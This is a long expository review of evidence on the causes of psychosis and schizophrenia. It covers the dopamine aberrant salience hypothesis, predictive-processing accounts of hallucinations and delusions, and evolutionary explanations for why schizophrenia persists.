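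Evidence from stimulants makes it more likely that dopamine is a cause of psychosis. Amphetamine makes neurons release dopamine, and people who take it repeatedly can develop a state resembling schizophrenia. Untreated patients also release more dopamine than healthy people after a dose of amphetamine, according to *Amphetamine-Induced Dopamine Release Predicts 1-Year Outcome in First-Episode Psychosis*. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) concludes that excess dopamine in the striatum is probably enough to cause hallucinations, though they may also occur without it.

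This evidence does not establish that patients release dopamine at the wrong times, because PET measures synthesis over many minutes and a badly timed burst would last a second or less. The location of the excess also fits the original hypothesis poorly. Kapur emphasised the mesolimbic pathway, which researchers associate with reward, but *Two Coordinates for Dopamine in the Basal Ganglia*, a 2026 review, places the most consistent increase in the associative striatum, a region more closely tied to thinking and planning.

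### L-DOPA and false patterns in healthy people

If badly timed dopamine makes neutral events seem meaningful, it should also affect how well people detect patterns in noise. Suppose the dopamine makes observer A, from the hidden-figure example, say yes on a fifth of trials regardless of what the image contains. Hits would rise from 84 to 87 per 100 and false alarms from 16 to 33. Sensitivity would fall from 2.0 to 1.6 and the criterion from 0 to −0.3, meaning observer A would be less accurate and more inclined to say yes.

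In 2010 Krummenacher and colleagues, including Peter Brugger, published an experiment of this kind with 20 men who believed in the paranormal and 20 sceptics. According to Time's description of an early account, the researchers briefly showed them real and made-up words, and intact and scrambled faces. Believers tended to report words and faces that were not there, while sceptics tended to miss real ones. L-DOPA reduced the sceptics' sensitivity and made them readier to say yes, as the hypothesis predicts. But it did not reduce the believers' sensitivity, and it made them slightly less ready to say yes.

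Half of each group took a placebo, so the result for sceptics compares about ten men on the drug with about ten on placebo. A comparison that small can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. It could easily miss a real effect in believers or produce a false one in sceptics. Believers might also respond less because their dopamine is already high, but the experiment did not measure this.

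Smith, Michalski and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled trial, reported in *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception*. They gave 48 healthy people 150 milligrams of L-DOPA on one day and a placebo on another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. About 75 minutes later, participants looked at 12 grainy pictures and wrote down any object they saw. Some pictures contained a faint object, such as a chair or a knife, and others were only noise.

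Participants made false alarms on 11.3% of pictures when on L-DOPA and 12.2% when on the placebo. These appear to be percentages of all the pictures, since the reported accuracy of about 82% would otherwise be impossible. If half the pictures contained only noise, participants saw an object in roughly 23% of the noise pictures when on L-DOPA and 24% when on the placebo. L-DOPA had no detectable effect on sensitivity or the criterion either.

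The result had a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of no increase, meaning it was 20 times as likely if L-DOPA did not increase false alarms as if it did. But that figure depends on the size of the increase considered, and Smith and colleagues allowed for such a wide range that half of the possible increases were larger than two standard deviations. For a small increase of 0.2 standard deviations, a rough recalculation gives a factor of only about 3 in favour of no increase. The trial also had a 39% chance of detecting an effect that small, compared with 96% for one of 0.5. Observer A's extra false alarms would amount to about one more in every six noise pictures, which the trial was probably large enough to detect. The trial is therefore good evidence against a sizeable effect but weak evidence against a small one.

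Evidence on other kinds of judgement is mixed. *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people* reports that L-DOPA and the antipsychotic haloperidol changed how often people attributed harmful intent to others in a game about sharing money. Smith and colleagues caution that this study had only about 30 participants. *Linking unfounded beliefs to genetic dopamine availability* (Schmack, Rössler and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among 102 healthy people, those whose genes leave more dopamine available had more paranormal, grandiose and suspicious beliefs. *Belief in omens and superstitions among patients with chronic neurological disorders* found less superstition in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. However, many of them take L-DOPA to replace lost dopamine, so it is hard to say how much dopamine the less superstitious patients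 had.

Kapur noted that a single dose of amphetamine does not make most healthy people psychotic, although it can briefly bring back symptoms in someone who has been psychotic before. In his account, a delusion develops only after a long run of strange experiences, and probably only in someone already prone to it. L-DOPA also gives neurons more dopamine to release without necessarily making them release it at the wrong times. The single-dose trial in healthy people by Smith and colleagues therefore counts against the simple idea that more dopamine makes people see more patterns, but it hardly tests Kapur's claim about timing.

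The pictures may also have been the wrong test, because a person can mistake a smudge for a chair without feeling that the chair means anything. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with the same kind of pictures in which L-DOPA made people more confident in their errors. Confidence may be more closely related than the number of errors to what changes in psychosis, but Smith and colleagues did not measure it in their own trial.

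### Prediction errors in the brain scanner

García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025), in *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, looked for abnormal learning signals in patients. They scanned 78 people with schizophrenia or the closely related schizoaffective disorder and 43 healthy people during a game. On each turn, players chose one of two images and won either 10 cents or nothing. In some pairs, one image won 80% of the time and the other 20%, and players had 16 turns to learn which was better. In the other pairs, both images won half the time. The researchers used each player's choices and winnings to calculate a prediction error for every turn, then looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with it.

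The two groups differed very little. The patients' signals were weaker in two small areas at the back of the brain that have no known role in reward, and were not stronger anywhere. Among the patients, those with more severe delusions had weaker signals in parts of the frontal cortex and in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Patients who more often felt that other people's words or actions referred to them showed a similar pattern. If excess dopamine produced delusions by exaggerating prediction errors, patients with worse delusions should have had stronger signals, not weaker ones.

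All the patients were taking antipsychotics, which might have hidden a difference from healthy people. Medication is less likely to explain the link with delusions, because that link remained when García-León and colleagues controlled for dose. They also left out 13 patients who had failed to learn the game, possibly including some with the most disturbed signals. Earlier meta-analyses disagree. One of 10 studies found no difference between patients and healthy people, while another of 14 found stronger signals in some brain areas and weaker ones in others, including the striatum.

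Defenders of the hypothesis have suggested that chaotic dopamine release masks the response to real rewards. Random extra release alone would make each patient's response harder to measure, but not smaller on average. To reduce the average, it would have to interfere with the response itself, perhaps by leaving less room for dopamine to rise. Others point out that dopamine neurons fire within milliseconds, while a scanner records changes in blood flow over several seconds. In a study of eight healthy people, amphetamine made the brain's response to an expected reward less extensive, so more dopamine does not always increase the activity seen on a scan.

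A more basic difficulty is that the game measured responses to money that players won or failed to win, while Kapur's hypothesis concerns dopamine that neurons release when nothing important has happened. Dopamine bursts at random moments would not follow the prediction errors in the game, so this analysis could not have found them. A patient might respond weakly to a coin but strongly to a stranger's cough. The result is a serious problem for the claim that delusions come from exaggerated reward prediction errors, but it doesn't rule out that neutral events seem important to patients for another reason.

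Buck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hallucinations by simulating people who learn too much from better-than-expected rewards. The simulated people became more confident in their false alarms but not readier to report a signal, whereas people prone to hallucinations tend to be both. A version in which the simulated people learned faster when a real signal came with a reward reproduced both features. Buck and colleagues argue that the aberrant salience hypothesis has been too vague about what the brain computes, which lets its supporters count very different results in its favour.

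### From importance to belief

Researchers have also tried to measure false importance directly with the Salience Attribution Test. Participants see pictures that differ in, for example, colour and shape, then respond as fast as they can to earn money. Only one of these features predicts a reward. If it is colour, someone who responds faster to one shape than to another is treating an irrelevant feature as important. *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?* compared 18 patients with 31 healthy people. In the first block of trials, the irrelevant feature changed response times by 34 milliseconds in patients and 13 in healthy people. In the second block, it changed them by 19 milliseconds in patients and 23 in healthy people. When asked how likely each picture was to bring a reward, patients did not exaggerate the importance of the irrelevant feature more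 than healthy people did.

Other results are also inconsistent. In *Longitudinal alterations in motivational salience processing in ultra-high-risk subjects for psychosis*, people at high risk rated the irrelevant feature as more important than healthy people did at the first visit, but the groups' response speeds did not show this difference. At a later visit, the groups differed in speed but not in ratings, because the feature had come to affect healthy people's speeds less. Neumann and Linscott (2018), in *Aberrant Salience*, found that 30 people with schizophrenia scored higher than 30 unaffected people on a questionnaire about experiences of aberrant salience, but not on the test's measure of response speed. Earlier work had found no relationship between the questionnaire and the test, so they may not measure the same thing.

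The evidence that patients respond too much to neutral cues is more consistent. According to *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience*, healthy people react more strongly to cues that predict a reward or punishment than to neutral ones, while patients show the opposite pattern in their reaction times, skin responses and brain activity. This fits Kapur's hypothesis, but reacting to a neutral cue in a laboratory is very different from feeling that it carries a message.

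The last step, from feeling that neutral events matter to having a delusion, has the least direct support. One of the few tests is *Exploring Candidate Mechanisms of Change of EMIcompass*, a November 2026 analysis of a treatment for young people. It found that the treatment reduced aberrant salience by about half a standard deviation, but that this reduction did not account for any change in early psychotic symptoms four weeks later. The trial had 86 participants and found no clear overall effect on those symptoms, so it could not rule out a modest link.

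A feeling of importance also does not explain why someone becomes certain that a delusion is true. Many people have déjà vu without concluding that they have lived through the moment before. Kapur suggested that patients may also jump to conclusions, but the evidence that this contributes to delusions is mixed. The belief could also cause the feeling, since someone who thinks that the police are following them has good reason to find a parked car significant. Kapur's argument that the feeling comes first relies largely on what patients remembered after they had become ill, when their delusions could already have affected how they interpreted the earlier months.

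## How the balance of expectation and evidence can produce false perceptions and beliefs

Whereas Kapur's hypothesis concerns how important an event feels, predictive processing concerns how far an event should change what a person already expects. This general theory of the brain, which researchers have also applied to psychosis, grew out of a suggestion by the nineteenth-century German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz that the brain unconsciously infers the causes of its sensations. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews a version in which higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels send back prediction errors.

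The effect of an error depends on precision, the confidence or weight that the brain gives to a prior or a piece of evidence. Mathematically, precision is 1 divided by the variance, so evidence with half the prior's standard deviation has four times the prior's precision.

Suppose an observer expects a tone, written as 1, and hears silence, written as 0. The observer's estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

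estimate = (prior weight × prior + evidence weight × evidence) ÷ (prior weight + evidence weight).

If the evidence has four times the weight of the prior, the estimate is (1 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2, and the observer is fairly sure there was no tone. With equal weights the estimate is 0.5. Starting from the prior and correcting part of the prediction error gives the same answers. In the first case the observer corrects 80% of the error, which gives 1 + 0.8 × (0 − 1) = 0.2. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also corrects errors, but here the size of the correction depends on how reliable the evidence is compared with the prior.

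| Expected | Sensed | Weight of prior | Weight of evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (1) | Silence (0) | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Tone (1) | Silence (0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tone (1) | Silence (0) | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Silence (0) | Tone-like noise (1) | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Silence (0) | Tone-like noise (1) | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

An observer who expects a tone and trusts that expectation too much can hear one in silence. An observer who expects silence can also hear a false tone, by trusting the evidence too much when background noise resembles one. Sterzer and colleagues compare this second mistake to that of a statistician who overestimates the precision of the data and so reports false positives. Both mistakes produce false alarms, so counting false alarms cannot distinguish them. An experimenter also has to control what people expect.

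Only the ratio of the weights affects the estimate. If the correct weights are 1 for the prior and 4 for silence, an observer can reach an estimate of 0.5 by raising the prior's weight to 4 or by lowering the weight of silence to 1. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes both as possible causes of hearing voices. Other evidence would correct the second mistake more easily. If a friend says there was no tone, and the observer gives this a weight of 4, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when the prior's weight is too high, and to 0.17 when the weight of silence is too low.

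### Hearing a tone after seeing a checkerboard

People say that almonds smell sweet, although the nose has no receptors for sweetness, because they have learned to associate the smell with a sweet taste. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce conditioned hallucinations, in which someone learns that two events go together and then perceives one when only the other occurs. Psychologists have produced these hallucinations for decades, in up to 95% of participants.

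Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used the method to test whether people who hear voices rely too much on what they expect. They recruited four groups:

| | Heard voices | Did not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosed illness | 15 | 15 |

The 15 people who heard voices daily but had no diagnosed illness gave a metaphysical explanation for the voices. Including them let the researchers separate the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill.

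The researchers first measured how loud a tone had to be for each person to hear it through white noise. Then, on each of 360 trials, participants saw a checkerboard and pressed a button to say whether they had also heard a tone, holding it down longer if they were more confident. At first, most trials contained a tone that the person could usually hear, so participants learned to expect one with the checkerboard. Later, fainter tones and trials with no tone became more common.

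All four groups reported some tones that did not exist. People who heard voices in daily life reported more of these tones, whether or not they had an illness. Based on the published statistics, the difference was large, at roughly 1.2 standard deviations. Voice-hearers were also more confident in their false reports.

The groups differed only when there was no tone or one so faint that people would detect it a quarter of the time. This may be because expectation matters most when evidence is weak, but a habit of saying yes would produce a similar pattern. If someone said yes on a fifth of the trials where they heard nothing, their yes answers would rise from 0% to 20% with no tone, from 25% to 40% with the faintest tone, and only from 75% to 80% with the loudest.

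Brain scans provide some evidence that participants really heard something. Parts of the auditory cortex that responded to real tones were more active when people falsely reported a tone than when they correctly reported none. However, random activity in these areas could also make someone report a tone without expecting one. The scans also showed no difference between the groups' brain responses during false reports, although voice-hearers made many more such reports.

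Powers and colleagues estimated how much each person relied on expectation by fitting a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter to that person's answers. The model represents beliefs at three levels: whether a tone is present, how strongly the checkerboard predicts a tone, and how quickly that association is changing. Another parameter, ν (nu), is the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. In the simple example, the estimate is 0.2 when ν is 0.25, 0.5 when ν is 1, and 0.8 when ν is 4.

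Voice-hearers had a ν about one standard deviation higher than people who did not hear voices, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were worse at recognising that the association was changing, a difference that appeared in another part of the model.

Powers and colleagues argue that the groups differed in perception, because the part of the model that turns perceptions into answers did not differ between them. But they estimated ν from the same button presses that recorded the false tones. Anyone who often reports tones in silence is likely to get a high ν, so a high ν does not independently confirm that expectation caused the reports.

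Fry and colleagues describe an older experiment with the same difficulty. Howells taught participants to associate tones with colours and told them that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately. These participants reported more conditioned hallucinations than people in a similar study without this pressure, but it is unclear whether the pressure changed what they saw or only what they were willing to report.

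### People at risk, noisy speech and spiders

Psychiatrists consider people to be at high risk of psychosis if they have mild psychotic symptoms, or if a parent or sibling has a psychotic disorder and their own ability to cope has recently declined. According to *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* (Mittal, Ellman and colleagues, 2021), between 15% and 30% of them develop psychosis. In the paper's preliminary data, people at high risk had more conditioned hallucinations than healthy people.

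A readiness to hear speech in noise can apparently help when speech is present, as in another test that Mittal and colleagues describe. Sine-wave speech replaces the main frequencies of a voice with whistles, and most people do not recognise it as speech until someone tells them. Before being told, 15 people at high risk noticed the speech more readily than 17 healthy people did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Poor attention or low motivation would have made them worse, so neither can explain the result.

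*Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* reports that high-risk participants behaved as if their priors were too precise on both tasks. The weight the model gave to a person's prior also predicted how many false tones they reported, but this is unsurprising because both measures came from the same task. Predicting their performance with sine-wave speech was a better test. The correlation was 0.75 in 23 people, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. The evidence also does not establish that strong priors come before psychosis, which would require finding out which participants later became ill.

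The source of an expectation also seems to matter. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) first asked 92 people without a psychiatric diagnosis whether distorted recordings contained a word. The half who reported more unusual perceptions in daily life were worse at telling speech from similar sounds without words. At the clearest setting, their sensitivity was 1.57, compared with 1.88 for the other half. They also had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to report a word, and at the clearest setting only they were biased towards hearing words.

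In a second experiment, 98 people heard a word in five increasingly clear versions and typed what they thought it was each time. Before the first version, they either saw a word on a screen, supposedly from speech recognition software, or guessed the word from a very unclear recording. The word on the screen was correct half the time. Participants guessed correctly only about 6% of the time, so on half of the guessing trials a program made recordings of whatever word they had typed and played those instead of the original word. This made people's own guesses about as reliable as the words on the screen.

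People prone to hallucinations were slower to abandon their own wrong guesses and gained less from a correct word on the screen. If they gave all prior expectations too much weight, they should have relied more on the screen too. They may have distrusted the software, since the instructions warned that it made mistakes, but everyone got the same warning. Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that ignoring other people's correct interpretations could help keep hallucinations going. However, the effects were very small. A person one standard deviation more prone to hallucinations was closer to their wrong guess by only about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

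The smoke detector principle suggests that signs of danger should make people more ready to perceive things. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) repeated the tone experiment online with 447 people, replacing the checkerboard with pictures of spiders for some and flowers for others. The people shown spiders did not report more false tones overall. Among them, those who feared spiders more seemed to report more false tones in the early and middle parts of the experiment and fewer near the end. Martin and colleagues suggest that fear made them learn the association faster and unlearn it faster when it weakened.

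That interpretation is tentative, because the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the key difference in false reports only just reached statistical significance. The experiment is also a weak test of the smoke detector principle, since the tone people falsely perceived was harmless. A better test would use a harmless cue to predict a spider. Martin and colleagues tried this but could not get people to learn the association.

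People prone to hallucinations again reported more false tones and had a higher ν, but hallucination-proneness accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in ν. A high rate of conditioned hallucinations also does not always go with a strong prior. *Persisting perceptual abnormalities in psychedelic users are associated with conditioned hallucinations* (Greenwald, Waade and colleagues, 2026) studied 186 people who had taken psychedelic drugs. Those with lasting perceptual changes had more conditioned hallucinations than the others. In the model, only less precise decision-making was consistently linked to these changes, and the weight of the prior was not.

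### Strong or weak priors?

Weak priors explain trema better than strong priors do. Conrad's patients found ordinary surroundings strange. A strong prior might make someone hear a voice in silence, but someone who relied too much on expectation should find the world more familiar than it is. If a person's predictions carry little weight, even a passing glance or a car door can seem unexpected and in need of explanation, much as in Kapur's account of aberrant salience.

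According to Sterzer and colleagues, the standard predictive account attributes psychosis to weak priors combined with too much trust in the senses. In support, they cite findings that patients are less susceptible to some visual illusions that depend on expectation, and that they fail to dampen the sensations caused by their own actions. Patients are also worse than healthy people at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at following its unpredictable changes of direction. The eye-tracking result is especially useful because a general impairment should make people worse at both.

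The standard account has trouble explaining fixed delusions. Suppose someone is certain that a neighbour is harmless (0), then sees a look that seems entirely hostile (1). If they move their estimate 80% of the way toward each new observation, it jumps to 0.8, but one uneventful day (0) should bring it down to 0.16. For the suspicion to last, they have to start giving new evidence much less weight. If they moved only 5% of the way each day after seeing the look, the estimate would take 41 uneventful days to fall below 0.1.

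To accommodate these facts, Sterzer and colleagues propose that different symptoms involve different priors:

| Symptom | Proposed imbalance |
|---|---|
| Hearing a voice | Strong expectation of hearing something |
| Attributing the voice to someone else | Weak prediction of one's own inner speech |
| Delusional mood | Weak expectations about what one is perceiving |
| Fixed delusion | Strong abstract beliefs, or memories that grow stronger with recall |

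On this view, the brain might compensate for unreliable low-level predictions, such as those about sounds and shapes, by relying more on abstract beliefs. Sterzer and colleagues cite a study of ambiguous images that offers some support. Healthy people prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge of both the whole image and its details, while those prone to delusions relied less on prior knowledge of the details.

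The balance might also change during the illness. Delusions can often change at first but tend to become fixed later. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that recalling a delusion may strengthen the memory of it, and that patients may come to see other people as unreliable and so discount their objections. People may also value a delusion because it gives them an identity. These are plausible explanations for why delusions become fixed, but a person could also become attached to a belief or distrust critics without any fault in how the brain weighs predictions.

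### Following a helicopter that moves

In *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder*, Fromm, Wieland and colleagues (2025) tested whether patients revise their beliefs too quickly or too slowly. They scanned 19 patients, who had been ill for almost ten years on average, and 40 healthy people during a game. Players had to predict where the next bag dropped by a hidden helicopter would land. The wind blew the bags slightly off course, and the helicopter usually stayed still but sometimes jumped to a new place without warning.

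A good player corrects nearly all the error after a jump, and less and less as more bags fall in the same area. For example, someone who averages the bags since the last jump gives the second bag a weight of one half and the tenth a weight of one tenth. The prior becomes more precise with each bag, until one lands so far away that the helicopter must have moved.

Patients and healthy people corrected similar shares of their errors overall (57% and 63%). After the helicopter jumped, however, patients corrected 75% and healthy people 84%. If it had moved 40 units, a typical patient's next prediction would still be 10 units off, compared with about 6 for a healthy person. Patients were not detectably more influenced than healthy people by whether a bag contained money, which was irrelevant to where the next bag would fall.

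Fromm and colleagues conclude that delusions could come from a tendency to keep old beliefs after the world has changed. This fits the proposal that priors are strong in established illness, but other results from the study weaken the conclusion. The groups also differed in how closely their corrections tracked the probability of a jump, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for verbal memory and processing speed. Patients with more severe psychotic symptoms made larger corrections after errors, whereas a simple theory of rigid beliefs would predict smaller ones.

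### Ruling out simple versions

"Strong prior" can refer to several different faults, and Buck and colleagues used simulations to find out which could produce hallucinations. Besides the reward-based versions of aberrant salience, they tested whether each of these changes would reproduce both the readiness to report signals and the confidence in false alarms:

| Change to the observer | Reports more signals? | More confident false alarms? |
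|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes |
| Faster learning about signals | No | Yes |
| Slower learning about signals | No | No |
| Initial expectation of a signal, with slower learning | Yes | Yes |
| Faster learning from signals than from their absence | Yes | Yes |

Slower learning is one way to represent a strong prior, because the observer holds on to an expectation despite new evidence. But slower learning alone does not explain false perceptions in many of these tasks, because a signal is present on half the trials. An observer who expects a signal half the time has no reason to favour either answer, however firmly they hold that expectation.

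An initial expectation of signals would solve this problem only if it lasted. Suppose an observer initially expects a signal on 80% of trials when the true rate is 50%. If they correct 10% of the error on each trial, their expectation will fall to about 54% after 20 trials. If they correct only 1%, it will still be about 75%. The strong-prior theory therefore requires both a bias towards hearing something and a reason why that bias is hard to unlearn.

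Faster learning is the closest of these changes to the idea that people with psychosis trust new evidence too much. Its failure counts against that idea as an explanation for hallucinations, but not for delusional mood, which the simulations did not cover. The simulations also cannot show which of the remaining versions is true of real people. Buck and colleagues found that standard experiments could not reliably recover the relevant settings even from simulated observers, whose true settings were known. They propose a task that varies the frequency of signals and the reward for saying yes independently, so that the remaining versions predict different results.

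### The possible benefits of ignoring errors

If people prone to psychosis discount new evidence, doing so could have advantages. *Autistic-Like Traits and Positive Schizotypy as Diametric Specializations of the Predictive Mind* (2022) proposes that autistic people give much weight to sensory prediction errors, that people high in positive schizotypy give them little weight, and that neither group adjusts the weight flexibly enough. A high weight leads to overfitting, in which a model of the world matches accidental details. A low weight could explain apophenia, along with a vivid imagination, more exploration and a tendency to infer too much about what others are thinking.

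Calling both tendencies specialisations implies that each is useful for something. A low weight on errors, for example, could make lasting patterns easier to detect. Suppose two fishers each keep a running estimate of the average catch in a bay, where catches vary by about 10 kilograms from day to day. One corrects 80% of every error and the other 10%. Random variation will typically throw the first fisher's estimate off by about 8 kilograms and the second's by about 2. The second is therefore much better able to notice that one bay yields 5 kilograms more than another, a lasting difference that the first would probably miss.

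The second fisher is also slower to correct a false belief. If both begin by overestimating the catch by 20 kilograms, then on average the first will be wrong by less than 1 kilogram after two days, while the second will still be wrong by about 7 kilograms after ten. But the low weight on new evidence only explains why the false belief lasts, not how it arose.

The evidence that people higher in schizotypy give prediction errors a low weight is mixed. *Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning* reports that among 86 healthy people, those higher in schizotypy adjusted their brain responses less to how reliable each error was (a correlation of −0.25). This fits the claim that they are inflexible. If they gave all errors a low weight, their overall response to errors should also have been weaker, but it was not detectably so. They also did slightly worse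 on the task. *Evidence of absence* found no relationship between schizotypy and how people's behaviour responded to prediction errors.

### Could any result count against the theory?

In the proposal about schizotypy, people trust their senses too little, whereas in the standard account of psychosis they trust them too much. Reviews of schizophrenia itself also disagree. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes it as a disorder in which people may give too much weight to their predictions and too little to what they sense, the reverse of the standard account that Sterzer and colleagues describe. If researchers can explain a weak prior by pointing to a low level of processing, and a strong one by pointing to a high level or a later stage of illness, almost any result will fit the theory.

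Crippen (2026) raises a related objection in *Errors or Adaptations*. Predictive theories of psychiatry often treat large, persistent prediction errors as signs of illness, but some errors persist because a person's expectations are useful. Someone who expects an attack and takes precautions may never be attacked. Their prediction keeps proving false, yet abandoning it could get them hurt. In wartime, it may be sensible to treat every loud noise as an attack even if most are harmless. Like the fisher who always drops a coin, a person who always takes precautions and stays safe doesn't find out whether they were necessary.

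Crippen also argues that these theories rely on unstated standards of what is normal. Western ideas about the self and personal control sometimes serve as the healthy baseline, so departures from them count as symptoms of schizophrenia. Someone from a culture with a different idea of the self could seem to have a faulty model when they have only learned a different one. And although supporters say that the brain evolved to guide action, they often judge its predictions by whether they are true. If they ignore the distinction between false beliefs and cautious actions, they could interpret a low threshold for acting as an inaccurate prior.

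Crippen argues that predictive processing becomes harder to falsify if either accurate or inaccurate predictions can be a cause or a consequence of mental illness. This objection is strongest against predictive processing as an explanation for everything, and weaker against specific claims, such as that people who hear voices will report more tones in silence after learning to expect them. That prediction could have failed in the checkerboard experiment, where hearing a false tone gave the voice-hearers no protection from anything.

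Sterzer and colleagues accept that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use, and call for experiments that could contradict theirs. To test the proposal about stages of illness, researchers would have to choose in advance which expectations to measure, then measure them repeatedly in the same people as they became ill. If the proposal is right, those people should give unusually little weight to their perceptual expectations during delusional mood, and unusually great weight to their delusions once these become fixed. The checkerboard and helicopter experiments tested people at only one stage, so neither could detect such a change.

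## Whether schizophrenia is a cost of useful pattern-seeking

About 1% of people develop schizophrenia at some point in their lives, and genes strongly influence who does. Liu, Everall and colleagues (2019), in *Interrogating the Evolutionary Paradox of Schizophrenia*, give its heritability as 64–80%. Heritability is the share of the variation in risk due to genetic differences between people. *The impact of treating parental bipolar disorder and schizophrenia* (2024) cites a Danish study of 2.7 million people in which the risk of schizophrenia was 7% for children with one affected parent and 27% for children with two.

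People with schizophrenia have far fewer children than other people, so natural selection should be removing the genetic variants that contribute to it. One hypothesis is that schizophrenia persists because the same variants make people better at finding patterns.

*Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa* (Power, Kyaga and colleagues, 2013) measured the loss of fertility in a cohort of 2.3 million people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970. Of these, 18,890 (0.8%) had a diagnosis of schizophrenia in hospital records. A fertility ratio of 1 means a group had as many children as the general population of the same sex, after correction for year of birth.

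| Fertility ratio | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People with schizophrenia | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Their unaffected brothers and sisters | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Patients had 0.61 children on average, compared with 1.76 for the whole cohort. Medication and time in hospital may have lowered the patients' figure, and people with the illness may have had more children in the distant past. Sweden also sterilised some people with psychiatric disorders until the 1970s, but most of those sterilised were women, and the loss of fertility was greater in men.

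Power and colleagues calculated that patients and their siblings, who made up about 2.2% of the cohort, would produce 1.6% of the next generation, about a quarter less than their current share. Schizophrenia should decline much more slowly, because most people who carry risk variants are neither patients nor patients' siblings. Geneticists usually treat the risk as a normally distributed "liability" to which many genes contribute, and assume that people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. If liability is 80% heritable, the Swedish figures imply that the rate of schizophrenia should fall by about 3% per generation.

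If 1% of people had the disorder and it halved their number of children, the rate would halve in about 30 generations by the same calculation. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge*, reports a much slower estimate of 180 generations. Roughly 400 generations have passed since farming began, so on either estimate schizophrenia should have become much rarer, unless something replaced the lost variants or made up for the smaller number of children. But nobody knows how common it was 10,000 years ago.

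### What the pattern-seeking explanation has to establish

The explanation combines three claims: a low threshold for perceiving patterns is adaptive, psychosis is an extreme form of the same tendency, and natural selection for the useful tendency keeps the illness in the population. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third. For example, sharp hearing helps animals avoid predators, but it doesn't follow that tinnitus is an extreme form of sharp hearing, or that tinnitus persists because sharp hearing is useful.

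To show that a low threshold for seeing patterns is adaptive, researchers would need to measure the harm that false alarms and misses caused in the conditions in which people evolved. Error management theory predicts that a low threshold is beneficial, but this prediction is based mostly on plausible guesses about that harm.

To show that psychosis is the extreme form of ordinary pattern-seeking, researchers would need to find that the same causes produce mild pattern-seeking in healthy people and delusions in patients. People with high positive schizotypy made slightly more false alarms, which is a start, but they did not detectably miss fewer real signals, as people with a low criterion for reporting a signal should.

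The claim about selection needs the most evidence. Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia would have to make healthy carriers more sensitive to patterns, and that sensitivity would have to give carriers enough extra descendants to offset the smaller number that patients have. A link between the variants and some other advantage, such as artistic talent, could help explain why schizophrenia persists, but it would not support the idea that pattern-seeking is responsible.

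### Do relatives benefit?

If risk variants help people who don't become ill, patients' brothers and sisters should benefit, since they share many of the same variants. Biologists call it balancing selection when a variant persists because its benefits in some people or conditions offset its harm in others. Power and colleagues listed what this and three other explanations predict:

| Explanation | Patients' children | Unaffected siblings' children |
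|---|---|---|
| Balancing selection | Fewer | More, in proportion to what patients lose |
| Variants that help one sex and harm the other | Fewer, especially in one sex | Fewer in that sex, more in the other |
| New mutations | Far fewer | No change |
| Variants that were harmless in past environments | Fewer | Slightly fewer |

The Swedish patients had about 1.15 fewer children each than the average person. To make up the difference, their 28,644 unaffected siblings would each have needed about 0.76 extra children, or 43% more than average. The sisters had only 2% more children than other women, and this excess disappeared when Power and colleagues accounted for other psychiatric disorders. The brothers had 3% fewer than other men.

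The method can detect compensation. Siblings of people with depression had slightly more children than average, which was enough to offset the loss in patients' own fertility because depression is common and the loss was small.

The difference between brothers and sisters might mean that some variants help women and harm men. Power and colleagues also suggest the simpler explanation that some brothers may have had mild, undiagnosed symptoms, since schizophrenia is more common and more severe in men.

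In *Reduced Fertility in Patients' Families Is Consistent with the Sexual Selection Model*, Marco Del Giudice (2010) argues that there could still be a benefit despite such results. As Lawn and colleagues summarise his argument, siblings share a patient's environment as well as genes, and growing up in a troubled household could reduce their chances of having children. A benefit might then exist in the wider population without showing up in patients' families.

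### Creativity and mating

The psychologist Daniel Nettle proposed that mild schizotypy makes people more creative and that creativity attracts partners. In 2006 he and Helen Clegg surveyed 425 British adults, including poets and visual artists. People who reported more unusual experiences tended to be more creative, and more creative people tended to have had more sexual partners. But the survey could not show that creativity had attracted the partners, and having more partners does not necessarily mean having more children.

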